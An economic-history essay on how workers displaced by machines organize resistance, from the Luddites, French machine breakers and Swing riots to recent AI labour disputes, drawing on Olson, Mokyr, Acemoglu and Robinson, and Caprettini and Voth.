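# Workers Displaced by Technology as a Force for Restraint, from the Luddites to the AI Strikes

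## Why concentrated job losses can produce organized opposition

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs to a machine or method that does the same work with fewer people. Many workers who lose a job this way look for another, but some have organized against the machine. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, gave that kind of resistance its name. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in film and television. In 2026 several unions are in dispute with employers over AI.

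These disputes are about pay and jobs, but they also bear on catastrophic risk, here meaning the chance that an AI system causes mass harm or escapes human control. If workers can make employers adopt AI more slowly, or on stricter terms, they might also slow the firms that build the most capable systems. They might not, because limiting what a film studio does with a chatbot is very different from limiting what an AI laboratory trains. Either way, it helps to know why some threatened groups organize while others do not, and what organized groups can do to an employer or a government.

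### Few losers, many winners

In a hypothetical case, a machine eliminates an occupation of 10,000 people, each of whom loses $200,000 in future earnings, or $2 billion in all. It also makes a product cheaper, saving 100 million buyers $50 each, or $5 billion in all. The country is $3 billion better off, but hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $50, while a person about to lose $200,000 may do that and much more. The workers are concentrated losers, a small group whose members each lose a lot, and the buyers are diffuse beneficiaries, a large group whose members each gain a little.

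In *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates his 1965 book, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) explains why groups like the buyers so rarely act. They face the free-rider problem, in which everyone in the group benefits if a campaign succeeds, including those who contributed nothing. A tariff on imports raises the price a farmer gets whether or not he pays dues to the farmers' lobby, and his dues alone will almost never decide whether the tariff passes. He therefore keeps his money, other farmers reason the same way, and there may be no lobby. The temptation to free-ride grows with the size of the group. A member who acts for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, while one who acts for a group of a million gets a millionth. Olson observes that no major country has an organization that most of its consumers belong to, and that the unemployed have not organized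 anywhere.

The 10,000 workers have a free-rider problem too. Suppose a $10 million campaign, funded by $1,000 from each worker, would certainly save their jobs, and each contribution adds one ten-thousandth to the chance of success. Each contribution is then worth $20 to the worker who pays it and $200,000 to the whole group. A purely selfish worker would keep the $1,000, even though the campaign returns $200 for every dollar spent.

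High stakes are therefore not enough for a group of this size. It also needs what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Unions have used conspicuous ones, such as the closed shop, where only members may hold the job, and the picket line. A trade that built a union years earlier to fight over wages already has these incentives in place when the new technology arrives. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, found the same pattern in the past. Groups resisted more easily if they lived close together, worked in old industries and had acted together before for other reasons. Britain's handloom weavers, as badly threatened as any group he knows of, were too scattered to slow the spread of the power loom.

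A workforce is strongest before machines displace it, because people who have already lost their jobs have no workplace to picket and cannot make union membership a condition of employment. Polls that find widespread worry about AI and jobs are weak evidence that organized opposition is coming. Tens of millions of slightly worried people, like the buyers with $50 at stake, each have little reason to organize.

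Some of those who gain from new technology are also concentrated, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a small subgroup of a large group may gain enough to act even if only its own members contribute. With a new machine, that subgroup is the employers who want to install it and the firms that sell it. They are few and have a lot of money at stake. In most of these fights, organized workers face them, while the people who buy the goods stay out of it.

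### What a stoppage is worth

A simple model can illustrate how a dispute over a new machine might end. Let S be what the machine saves the employer, D the damage that a stoppage can do to the employer, and L what the workers lose if the machine comes. The employer may be willing to pay the workers to accept the machine, but never more than S, because it would be cheaper to do without the machine, and never more than D, because it would be cheaper to sit out the stoppage. The workers will not willingly settle for less than L. If L is the smallest of the three sums, the two sides can therefore reach a settlement. If S is the smallest, the employer gives up the machine, and if D is the smallest, the employer sits out the stoppage and keeps the machine.

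| Smallest sum | S | D | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | $100m | $80m | $60m | Buyout at between $60m and $80m |
| D | $100m | $20m | $60m | The machine comes and the workers get at most $20m |
| S | $40m | $80m | $60m | The workers block the machine |

When L is smallest, both sides can gain from a buyout, in which the workers accept the machine in return for money, guaranteed pay or job security. When D is smallest, the employer would still be $80 million better off with the machine after a full stoppage, so threatening to strike can win the workers at most $20 million, a third of what they lose. When S is smallest, the employer would risk losing $80 million to save $40 million, and could not buy the workers' consent for less than $60 million, so it gives up the machine.

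If the machine in the last row improved until it saved $400 million, and the other two figures stayed the same, L would be the smallest sum and the workers would sell. They would block the machine only if they could do more than $400 million of damage and stood to lose more than $400 million themselves. L cannot exceed what they would have earned in the rest of their careers, and D cannot exceed what the business is worth, but S can keep growing as the machine increases output. Blocking should therefore be rare when a technology is very profitable, with workers negotiating over the price instead.

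Some evidence supports this, although it comes from lobbying by firms. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) models an old industry that pays legislators to burden a new one with regulation. Suppose the new technology yields m times as much output from the same inputs, each unit of input costs c to make, and regulation adds t to this cost. The new technology spreads at once, whatever the lobby does, if m × (c/(c + t))^α is at least 1, where α measures how strongly output responds to the input. If regulation doubles the cost and α is one half, the new technology spreads at once when it is at least about 41% more productive than the old one.

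Comin and Hobijn then examined 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over 215 years. Where legislators were easy to influence, as under military rule or weak courts, the technologies held back most were those with a close older rival, which its producers could hope to protect. These producers are not strikers, so the finding supports the model only indirectly. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if economic losers can slow a modest improvement but have little hope against a great one.

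Of the three sums, D is the one workers can do most about. It is high at a chokepoint, a place or task that production cannot continue without and that cannot be quickly replaced. It falls when the employer can bypass the workers by moving the work to places, firms or people they do not control. The cotton mills of Bombay show the harm a bypass can do. *Innovation and Its Enemies* (Mokyr 1996) reports that Indian spinners kept larger spindles out of the mills in the 1920s and 1930s. Bombay lost much of its market to other areas in the same years, and the paper cites research attributing that loss to union militancy. But spinners elsewhere in India also blocked the spindles, so resistance to the machine can hardly explain all of Bombay's loss.

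The model leaves out several problems. Strikers lose wages, which weakens their threat, and neither side knows the other's figures. Workers who would gladly sell can gain by pretending they would not, and Mokyr notes that resistance has often served as such a bargaining chip. A more serious problem is that the employer pays for a buyout over years, in wages or job guarantees, and once the machine is running the workers may have nothing left to threaten with if the employer breaks its promise. *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) assumes that the firm adopts the machine first and bargains over wages afterwards, because firms and unions often cannot commit themselves credibly in advance. A union in that position can reasonably refuse a machine even if its savings would have been enough to compensate everyone.

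### Most unions do not resist

Outright opposition is less common than the Luddites' fame suggests. Dowrick and Spencer cite a 1984 survey of 775 British plants in which 6% of union representatives strongly resisted technical change, 27% slightly resisted it, and the other two thirds favoured it. The survey covered all kinds of technical change, including much that threatened nobody's job, so it does not show how unions behave when a machine would eliminate an occupation.

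Dowrick and Spencer's own explanation depends on the elasticity of labour demand, which measures how much more labour employers want when it becomes cheaper. Suppose a machine makes each worker 10% more productive and wages don't change. Each unit of work now costs the firm less, so it sells more and wants more work done. If the elasticity is 2, the extra demand exceeds the labour saved and employment rises by about 10%. If it is 0.5, employment falls by about 5%. Most of the industry-level estimates they quote are below 0.5. Demand for labour is more elastic at a single firm, because the firm can take customers from its rivals. Dowrick and Spencer conclude that opposition is most likely from unions that care more about jobs than wages and that cover a craft or an industry where competition is weak. A union at one firm in a competitive market has more to gain from the machine.

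Parker (2022) argues in *Adapt or Resist?* that a union's response to automation depends on who belongs to it. A union of one occupation bears nearly all the harm, while a union of many occupations also has members who keep their jobs and may profit from a more competitive employer. If the leaders of a mixed union fight automation and fail, they answer to the members who never wanted the fight. Rotterdam's dockworkers, mostly in one line of work, shut the port for 24 hours in January 2016 and accepted automation that July in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. The Las Vegas union of cooks, housekeepers, bartenders and porters had authority to strike in 2018 and settled for retraining and advance notice. Two examples prove little, and a port is a far better chokepoint than a hotel, so the power to disrupt may explain the difference as well as membership does.

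The broader statistical evidence is also mixed. *Unions, innovation, and technology adoption*, which pools earlier studies from several countries, found that unions reduce investment in innovation in every country, though less so over time. *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (2021) used British and Norwegian workplace data and found that local bargaining encourages new products, sometimes together with new technology. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a union can welcome a new product and still oppose a machine that replaces its members.

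### The political route

Workers who cannot win at the plant can turn to the state. Mokyr holds that resistance to technology almost always works outside the market, through laws, licences, strikes or violence. The reason is that a market has no way to register a "no". People who like a new product can buy it, but people who dislike it can only refrain, and that does not stop anybody else. Mokyr puts this as a formula in which a society's decision on a technology is a weighted mixture of three procedures:

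G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

G_M is the verdict of the market, G_D that of an authorized body such as a parliament, court or panel of experts, and G_V that of a popular vote. The share of decisions left to the market is α, which is unrelated to the α in the lobbying model. Losers first try to reduce α, then try to win in whichever forum now decides. In one of his cases, from 1561, a Nuremberg coppersmith improved the lathe, and the city council, influenced by a rival guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft.

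Mokyr argues that the success of resistance to a new technology depends on how much the losers have at stake, how concentrated they are compared with the winners, and which side the authorities take. The history of printing illustrates this. The scribes' guilds opposed the press in the 1460s but soon gave up, since the benefits were vast and a scribe could find work as a clerk. The printers' guilds that followed had more power and largely froze printing technology for about three centuries. In 1772 the guild in Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

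Two economists, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, think this kind of explanation looks at the wrong losers. A group that loses income and has no political power cannot stop anything. A group that has power and is certain to keep it has no reason to, since it can let the technology in and tax the proceeds. That leaves those who hold power and expect the technology to cost them that power. In simplified notation, a ruling group that also owns the old industry will block if

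(b − a)T + P − aR > K

where b and a are its chances of staying in power if it blocks or allows the technology, T is what it makes from holding office, P its profit from the old industry, R the tax it could collect from the new one, and K the cost of blocking. Take T = 100, P = 20, R = 50 and K = 10. A ruler who is sure to stay in power either way (b = a = 1) has −30 on the left side and lets the technology in. One whose chances are 0.9 with blocking and 0.5 without has 35 and blocks. If the technology is so good that R is 150, even this insecure ruler allows it, which agrees with the earlier result about large S.

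Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical case is how the landed aristocracy of nineteenth-century Europe responded to industry. Countries adopted railways at very different speeds. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, against 501 km in the Russian empire and 1,357 km in the Habsburg lands. Landowners in all of these countries stood to lose income from industry. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that those in Britain and Germany felt politically secure and allowed industry to grow, while those in Russia and Austria-Hungary feared revolution. They call their account of why the elites differed speculative. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), they added that rulers who face strong competition also innovate, because they would lose office otherwise. Rulers who block innovation are partly entrenched but still afraid of losing power. A foreign threat can change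 their minds, as defeat in the Crimean War did in Russia.

If this is right, it is discouraging for displaced workers, who have usually lost income but never had much power to lose. But the lobbying data described above suggest that purely economic losers do slow some technologies. *Leave it to losers* (2013), a blog post on this line of work, objects that the models seem to allow contradictory outcomes, with concessions to political losers explaining some events and revolution explaining others. The argument about taxes also fits a landed aristocracy much better than a union, since dockworkers can close a port but cannot tax cranes. If the cranes make them dispensable, they lose that power along with their wages. Workers at a chokepoint are in that sense political losers on a small scale, and they have the same reason as the Tsar's nobles to distrust a promise of later compensation.

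Mokyr's position also has weaknesses. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that many of the groups in his histories, including the Luddites, failed in the end, and that there are few cases in which economic losers stopped a major change. Mokyr concedes that the effects of resistance are hard to measure. In the 1992 article, he describes organized losers as a lobby that serves itself at society's expense, but he also grants that some resistance keeps out costly failures and that nobody can know beforehand which inventions will turn out like asbestos. He gives this case for resistance more weight in the 1996 paper. People who oppose a technology out of self-interest may also be giving a sound warning, but not always. American meatpackers, for example, pushed for federal meat inspection in 1890 and 1891 to hold off competition from refrigerated railway cars.

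### Five outcomes, and what each of them limits

A dispute over a machine can end in several ways, and "the workers won" covers too many of them. Five outcomes are worth keeping apart:

- Blocked: the employer does not use the technology for as long as the workers keep up their opposition.
- Delayed: the technology arrives, but measurably later than it would have without them.
- Bought out: the workers accept it in return for money, guaranteed pay or job security, as Pacific coast dockworkers did in 1960.
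- Restricted in use: the employer may use it, subject to rules on how, where or on whom.
- Defeated: it arrives on the employer's terms, with little or nothing for the workers.

One dispute can pass through more than one of these outcomes. If workers block a machine for ten years and it comes in the eleventh, it was delayed, so any judgment of the outcome needs a date. A buyout may leave the workers well off without slowing the machine, and in terms of restraint that is closer to a defeat than a victory.

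With AI, it also matters whether limits apply to deployment or to frontier development. Deployment is the use of finished systems in products, firms or public services. Frontier development is the training and testing of the most capable systems by the few firms able to build them. Workers lose their jobs to deployment, and all five outcomes above describe limits on deployment or the lack of them. Catastrophic risk may arise earlier, because a system could escape control while its developer is still testing it, before any employer has bought it. Limits on deployment could affect development indirectly by reducing what developers earn, but the effect would be weak if the limits covered only a small part of the market.

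Most decisions to automate happen inside firms, as Parker notes, so the workers' usual tool is the union contract. It binds only the employers who sign it, and only for the workers it covers and the years it runs. It can require notice before a new system comes in, forbid certain uses, guarantee jobs, set pay for work that the machine takes over, and send disputes to an arbitrator. But it does not bind a non-union rival, a supplier abroad or the company that developed the AI. In the United States, an employer must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products it chooses to develop, and federal law prohibits most strikes and boycotts aimed at a company other than the workers' own employer. Actors can strike a studio over its use of an AI system, but they have little power over the laboratory that trains the system unless its own staff organize or a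 legislature acts.

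## English machine breakers, 1811 to the 1830s

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machinery between March 1811 and early 1817. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, in the story they told, flattened his stocking frame with a hammer after a reprimand. Workers in several different trades signed threatening letters with his name. They objected to machines that employers used to cut their wages or to make inferior goods, and both the machines and the grievances differed by region. Binfield (2004), who edited a collection of their writings, rejects the modern use of "Luddite" to mean a person who dislikes technology in general.

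### Three trades and three machines

The first Luddites were the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties, who made stockings at home or in small workshops. Merchants called hosiers gave them work and paid by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the weekly rent whether or not they had work. In *Engines of Mischief*, Randall (2006) traces their anger to three changes. Piece rates were falling along with demand. Investors from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out, which brought in more people to compete for the work, many without a full apprenticeship. Some hosiers were also using wide frames to knit flat cloth, which was cut and sewn into cheap stockings. Knitters called these stockings "cut-ups" and thought they were ruining the trade's reputation.

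Knitters had long used the wide frame without complaint to make pantaloons and other goods, and they objected only when hosiers began using it to make stockings. They wanted to restrict how the frame was used, and they believed a charter from Charles II already did so. The charter allowed only stockings of the traditional make and provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles".

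The croppers of Yorkshire faced machines that would replace them altogether. A cropper finished woollen cloth by cutting its nap, the raised fibres on the surface, with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap and the shearing frame cut it. Merchants needed a smooth finish to sell the cloth, so the croppers could hold up sales by refusing to work, which helps to explain why they had one of the strongest craft unions outside London. A rule about how employers used the shearing frame would not have helped them much, so they wanted it gone.

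Machine breakers in Lancashire and Cheshire mainly targeted the steam-powered loom. It had existed since the 1780s but could not weave even coarse calico at a profit until about 1811. Cotton weavers, who worked at home, saw that it would end their trade. Their protests mixed with food riots and radical politics far more than the knitters' did.

All three trades were in a slump. Britain's economic war against Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were bad. Wages fell while food prices rose, so it is hard to separate the effects of the machines from those of hunger.

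### What the workers had already tried

By 1811 Parliament had outlawed most of the ways workers could resist machines. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions, and Horn's *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005) counts more than 60 acts against collective action by workers between 1793 and 1820. Despite the ban, the croppers remained organized, and 3,000 cloth weavers in Gloucestershire belonged to a society that campaigned for stricter apprenticeship rules. But an illegal union could hardly sign an agreement with an employer and then sue to enforce it.

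Older laws had protected some trades. A statute of 1563 let magistrates fix wages every year, and gig mills had been illegal since the reign of Edward VI. Workers in the woollen trades asked the authorities to enforce the old rules, but the large manufacturers asked Parliament to repeal them. Parliament repealed the woollen rules in 1809. Five years later it also repealed the apprenticeship statutes and ended the magistrates' power over wages.

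Petitioning also achieved little. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes mass petitioning by weavers, including one petition with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures, but a parliamentary committee in 1808 gave them nothing of substance. Soldiers broke up the weavers' meetings in Manchester and shot two of them dead. A strike then won a 20% wage rise, but employers were cutting wages again by late 1810. The weavers also tried and failed to negotiate limits on the use of power looms.

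The knitters had also turned to Parliament, which in the late 1770s rejected a bill to regulate their wages and the use of apprentices. Knitters in and around Nottingham responded by destroying some 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, an employer who had given evidence against the bill. By 1811 most of the Luddite trades had already sought help from the state and failed to get it.

### The Midlands, 1811 and 1812

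Early in 1811 the knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and disabled the frames without smashing them, by removing the jack-wires. They left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd went to Arnold and smashed 50 or 60 frames.

Two weeks later the hosiers held a public meeting, where they condemned the attacks and recommended that the trade return to the old prices for properly made stockings. Frame-breaking largely stopped for the summer. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, thinks this was mainly because the hosiers under attack had come to terms, though short nights also made raids harder. The concession lasted about six months.

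Trade worsened in the autumn, more hosiers turned to wide frames, and the raids resumed. On 10 November the defenders of a hosier's house at Bulwell shot one raider dead. The others forced their way in and broke every wide frame but left the ordinary frames alone. Later that month the hosiers agreed to move their prices closer to what the knitters wanted, and some in the silk trade added sixpence a pair. The knitters published a letter of thanks listing the firms that had signed. According to Randall, the letter clearly implied that those firms' frames were now safe.

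On 4 December the hosiers offered to consider proposals from the knitters if the disorder ended. The violence eased, then returned when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore any agreement. The hosiers had their own free-rider problem. All of them would have been safer if everyone had paid the agreed prices, but one who paid less could undersell the others, and nobody could force him to comply. Some of the leading hosiers in Nottingham did not want a compromise, and they joined the town's officials in a secret committee with £2,000 to reward informers.

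Hosiers in Derby made concessions little more than a week after frame-breaking reached their county. Roberts credits these concessions with confining the frame-breaking mostly to villages near the Nottinghamshire border.

The Midlands had 151 reported Luddite incidents from March 1811 to February 1812, all but a few dozen in Nottinghamshire. Horn puts the damage at about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, or 4%, worth £6,000 to £10,000. This loss was too small to stop the industry, but the raids put pressure on hosiers, mainly because the other 24,000 frames were just as exposed, in cottages and small shops across dozens of villages that no army could guard.

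The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, which the Home Secretary called the largest force ever used against a local disturbance. In February 1812 he introduced the Frame Breaking Act, which raised the maximum penalty from fourteen years' transportation to death, and it became law in March. Nottingham's town clerk, who opposed the Luddites, had advised against it because his informers said they would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. The offences tried in March predated the Act, so the court had to use the older law. It transported five men and acquitted the rest. Randall agrees that the Act was of little use to prosecutors, but he thinks the threat of hanging, together with more troops, changed the mood in the region. Frame-breaking had almost stopped by the end of March.

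The knitters went back to Parliament that spring. Within days, their committee collected more than 10,000 signatures for a bill that would regulate the trade and bind the hosiers who ignored voluntary agreements. The lobbying became harder in April, when two men shot and wounded a hosier who had cut the wages of two women and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. Parliament removed most of the bill's substance, and in July the House of Lords rejected what was left. Lord Sidmouth, the new Home Secretary, said he hoped nobody would bring such a principle before the House again.

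### Yorkshire and Lancashire, 1812

The croppers' campaign started in February 1812 and at first went better than the knitters'. Many of the shearing frames around Huddersfield stood in small workshops, whose owners had bought them reluctantly, only to compete with the big mills. Groups of armed men with blackened faces broke the frames at night and left before soldiers could arrive. One owner, James Brook, had already taken his new frame apart out of fear. The raiders smashed it anyway but left his hand shears undamaged. By early April most of the small workshops had no working frames.

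The large mills still had their frames. Cloth finished by machine cost less, so small masters who gave up their frames would lose customers as long as those mills kept running. The mills took work away from shops that the croppers could control and did it in buildings that they could not enter. On the night of 11 April, about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, which he defended with five soldiers and four of his workers. The defenders fired about 140 rounds in twenty minutes, according to History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites*. The attackers never got inside, and two of them died of their wounds.

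After that defeat some of the croppers turned to murder. An attempt on Cartwright failed, but on 28 April four men shot William Horsfall, another mill owner, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. He died two days later. The killing did not stop any large mill, and Yorkshire's Luddites moved on to stealing arms. The authorities took months to charge anybody with the murder. One of the four, Benjamin Walker, then gave evidence against the other three in return for his freedom. A special court at York convicted them on 6 January 1813 and had them hanged within two days. Eight days later another fourteen men went to the gallows at York. Some of these had taken part in the attack on Rawfolds, but many of the court's cases had little to do with machines.

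Lancashire's campaign was shorter and more open. On 14 April 1812 a crowd of more than 3,000 in Stockport broke into a steam-weaving mill in daylight and destroyed its looms. A week later crowds attacked Daniel Burton's factory at Middleton on two successive days. Defenders killed five people on the first day, and the crowd wrecked Burton's house on the second. The firm soon announced that it would stop using its looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover the losses. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms. These attacks closed two factories, but Randall finds that the weavers won no concessions anywhere on the use of power looms.

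By then the government had deployed about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had when he began his campaign in Portugal and Spain in 1808. One historian whom Randall cites estimates that the total, including local militia, was nearer 35,000. The courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in the winter of 1812–13, in 1814 and in 1816, when knitters destroyed a few hundred more frames. It died out early in 1817.

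The movement faded partly because of repression, but Binfield also lists the end of the trade restrictions, some fall in food prices, and concessions on wages and the use of machines. He takes this as evidence that machinery alone was never the main cause of the Luddites' anger.

### Bargaining by riot

The historian Eric Hobsbawm gave the most influential account of these events in a 1952 essay, *The Machine Breakers*. He called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He argued that workers often had nothing against their employers' machines, but broke them, or threatened to, to get better wages. In 1789, for example, striking miners at Long Benton near Newcastle destroyed the gear at the pithead and smashed pumping engines at other collieries. The engines did not replace miners, who needed them to work deep seams.

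Bargaining of this kind made sense where ordinary strikes were weak. Binfield notes that workers spread over many small workshops could not easily organize a large strike. In a slump, a strike left a hosier with less to sell, but he also had fewer customers, and other knitters wanted the work. A broken frame cost him £6 to £10 at once. In terms of the earlier model, frame-breaking let the knitters do more damage without going unpaid for weeks.

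Hobsbawm's account fits the Midlands much better than Yorkshire. The knitters made demands that a hosier could meet, stopped when he met them, and spared the hosiers who signed. The croppers could not offer a mill owner such a deal, because they wanted him to give up the machine that gave him his advantage. Randall also disputes the idea that workers broke machines because they did not yet have unions. The croppers and the cotton weavers were well organized by the standards of the time, and the communities that signed the knitters' petition had also protected the frame-breakers.

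Hobsbawm also held that machine breaking sometimes worked. Horn, who cites him among others, describes a consensus among historians that it had limited and mostly temporary successes in Britain. The main cases, including the threshing-machine riots of 1830, are these:

| Machine | Place and date of attacks | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Somerset, 1776 and 1781 | No widespread use until the late 1780s |
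| Mechanized spinning | Leicester, 1787 | Apparently discouraged for about a generation |
| Gig mill | West of England, 1799–1802 | Did not return until after 1815 |
| Wide frame used for stockings | Nottingham area, 1811–12 | "Cut-ups" stopped and wages rose, both briefly |
| Shearing frame | Yorkshire, 1812 | Small workshops gave it up for a time; large mills kept it |
| Power loom | Lancashire and Cheshire, 1812 | Two factories closed; no agreement to limit looms |
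| Threshing machine | Southern England, 1830 | Far fewer in use for at least a generation |

Other historians see only defeat. History Today concludes that the Luddites "completely failed to halt the spread of technology", and Mokyr and David Landes also give them little weight. The later history of the power loom supports this view. When Lancashire weavers rose again in 1826, they attacked 21 factories and smashed 1,000 looms, about six times as many as had stood in the Westhoughton mill. But workers who fail to stop a machine for good may still delay it by ten or fifteen years, which could be most of the remaining career of a forty-year-old cropper. Measured by delay, the best results came before the Luddites, in the West of England.

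### Delays in the West of England

The woollen workers of Wiltshire, Somerset and Gloucestershire fought several machines in turn. Griffin compares how they and workers in the North reacted to the scribbling engine, which combed wool for spinning. Yorkshire workers soon accepted it, because journeymen there did the scribbling as one of several tasks in a clothier's workshop. In the West, scribbling was the whole occupation of a specialist group of men, who resisted the engine fiercely when a manufacturer introduced it at Bradford-on-Avon in 1791 and again when others tried it elsewhere. This agrees with Parker's argument that unions of a single occupation have the most reason to fight.

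Lancashire workers burned the first spinning jennies in the late 1760s but soon tolerated them because the cotton industry was growing fast enough to employ the people the machines displaced. Somerset had no such boom, and riots kept the jenny out of general use there for about a decade.

The longest delay followed the Wiltshire Outrages of 1802. Shearmen, as croppers were called in the West, struck against new gig mills and sent threatening letters, and somebody burned several mills and other property belonging to clothiers. Courts refused to rule that the machines were a public nuisance, but most clothiers avoided gig mills and shearing frames for years. Horn dates the return of the gig mill to after 1815. A few determined owners kept using the machines under armed guard, as at Rawfolds ten years later, but in the West most others did not follow their example.

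This was a success for the shearmen, but Horn notes that the clearest victory for English machine breakers outside the city of Leicester came in a region that was quickly losing ground to the Yorkshire industry, and in a trade that cotton was steadily displacing. Resistance may have contributed to the region's decline, or it may have lasted because employers in a declining region had less to gain from new machines. It is unclear from the histories which explanation is right. In either case, buyers could get machine-finished cloth from Yorkshire, so the resistance delayed the machines only locally.

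Evidence of a national delay is weaker. In 1792 Manchester weavers burned a factory with 24 early power looms, and the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari considers this the main reason the power loom spread so late. But Randall points out that the loom did not work well enough to be profitable until about 1811, so manufacturers had a good reason to wait even without the fire.

### What happened in France

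Horn argues that machine breaking did much more to slow industry in France, where it came a generation earlier and during a revolution. On 14 July 1789, the day a crowd in Paris stormed the Bastille, woollen workers marched into the textile suburbs of Rouen and broke or burned English-style spinning machines. By the end of autumn, crowds around the city had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. English Luddites broke more stocking frames than that in 1811 and 1812, but French employers reacted very differently from English ones.

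At Troyes, in Champagne, rioters killed the mayor that September after placards accused him of favouring machines. They destroyed only a few machines, but the next day the city banned mechanized spinning, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Several textile firms quietly dropped plans to buy new equipment and moved into linen or fine hand-weaving. The firms explained to the National Assembly that crowds often attacked machines during riots. Serious investment in machinery did not resume there until Napoleon came to power ten years later.

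At Saint-Étienne, a metalworking town, fork makers gathered outside the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had built water-powered machines to stamp out metalware. He offered to stop work on them and gave two essential cylinders to the mayor for safekeeping. A crowd destroyed the workshop the next day, before troops arrived. Sauvade had invested 5,000 livres and received 1,500 in compensation. He later moved his fork-making to the Vosges, where the industry did well, while it died out in Saint-Étienne.

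Horn argues that state support for manufacturers was the decisive difference between England and France. English manufacturers could count on soldiers, judges and Parliament, so they kept investing even in districts known for machine breaking. James Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning jenny, moved to Nottinghamshire after Lancashire crowds destroyed his machines in the 1760s, although Nottinghamshire had about as much unrest. French manufacturers feared that a riot might become another revolution, and local officials often preferred to placate the crowd. Horn concludes that this difference helped put England about a generation ahead of France in factory technology by 1815.

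The argument explains why similar amounts of damage had such different effects, but it is probably overstated. France went through revolution, civil conflict and more than twenty years of war, any of which could have discouraged investment. Horn himself blames transport problems, shortages of raw materials and the war for the slow progress under Napoleon. Two earlier historians of French industry, Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, did not think workers' hostility was a serious obstacle. Sauvade's machines did eventually run, in another part of the country. The strongest evidence is from Troyes, where manufacturers gave the fear of riots as their reason.

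### The threshing-machine riots of 1830

The largest wave of machine breaking in England took place on farms. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk and husk, was the main winter work of many farm labourers and provided up to half of their winter income. They did it by hand with a flail, a hinged wooden stick. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it more quickly after 1810, as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times.

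In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines. The riots spread to 45 counties over the next two years, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine breaking, looting and attacks on officials. The rioters wrote in the name of "Captain Swing", after the swinging part of the flail. Records of individual incidents show attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, when the riots were at their height, though Horn writes that the rioters broke thousands.

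A wet year, a poor harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, and strain on the parish relief system all contributed to the unrest. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how much the machines mattered. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually in the sale or lease of a farm, and added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. They matched these to the riots recorded in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without one. After adjusting for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots.

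This does not prove that the machines caused the riots, because some other feature of a parish could have encouraged both. Farmers may also have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. The advertisements left out most of the machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had appeared in an advertisement.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects the number of machines but should have no other influence on riots. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and farmers in Britain grew less wheat on heavy clay. The method has two steps:

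Machines = a₀ + a₁ × (share of heavy soil) + other factors

Riots = b₀ + b₁ × (machines predicted by soil) + other factors

A parish with only heavy soil had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines and about 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each machine added about 6.4 riots (0.218 divided by 0.034).

That assumption could be wrong, since wheat parishes might have been more restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth found no sign of this in their data. The share of heavy soil was unrelated to poor relief, population density, occupations or unrest before 1830. It was connected with riots only after the machines had spread.

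The size of the estimate, 6.4 riots per machine, is harder to accept because it implies more riots than took place. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which would mean 0.40 riots per parish, but the actual average was 0.31. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 3 to 9.5 riots per machine, and each recorded machine represents several because most never appeared in the sources. The study is good evidence that threshing machines were an important cause of the riots, but much weaker evidence of how many riots each one caused.

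The effect also depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of the parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons use simple correlations, because the soil method does not work well in smaller samples. They fit what happened in Lancashire, where workers tolerated the jenny once cotton was booming. In an LSE blog post, Caprettini and Voth conclude that modern societies should consider better welfare and more alternative jobs instead of slowing the adoption of technology.

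### Whether the threshing machines came back

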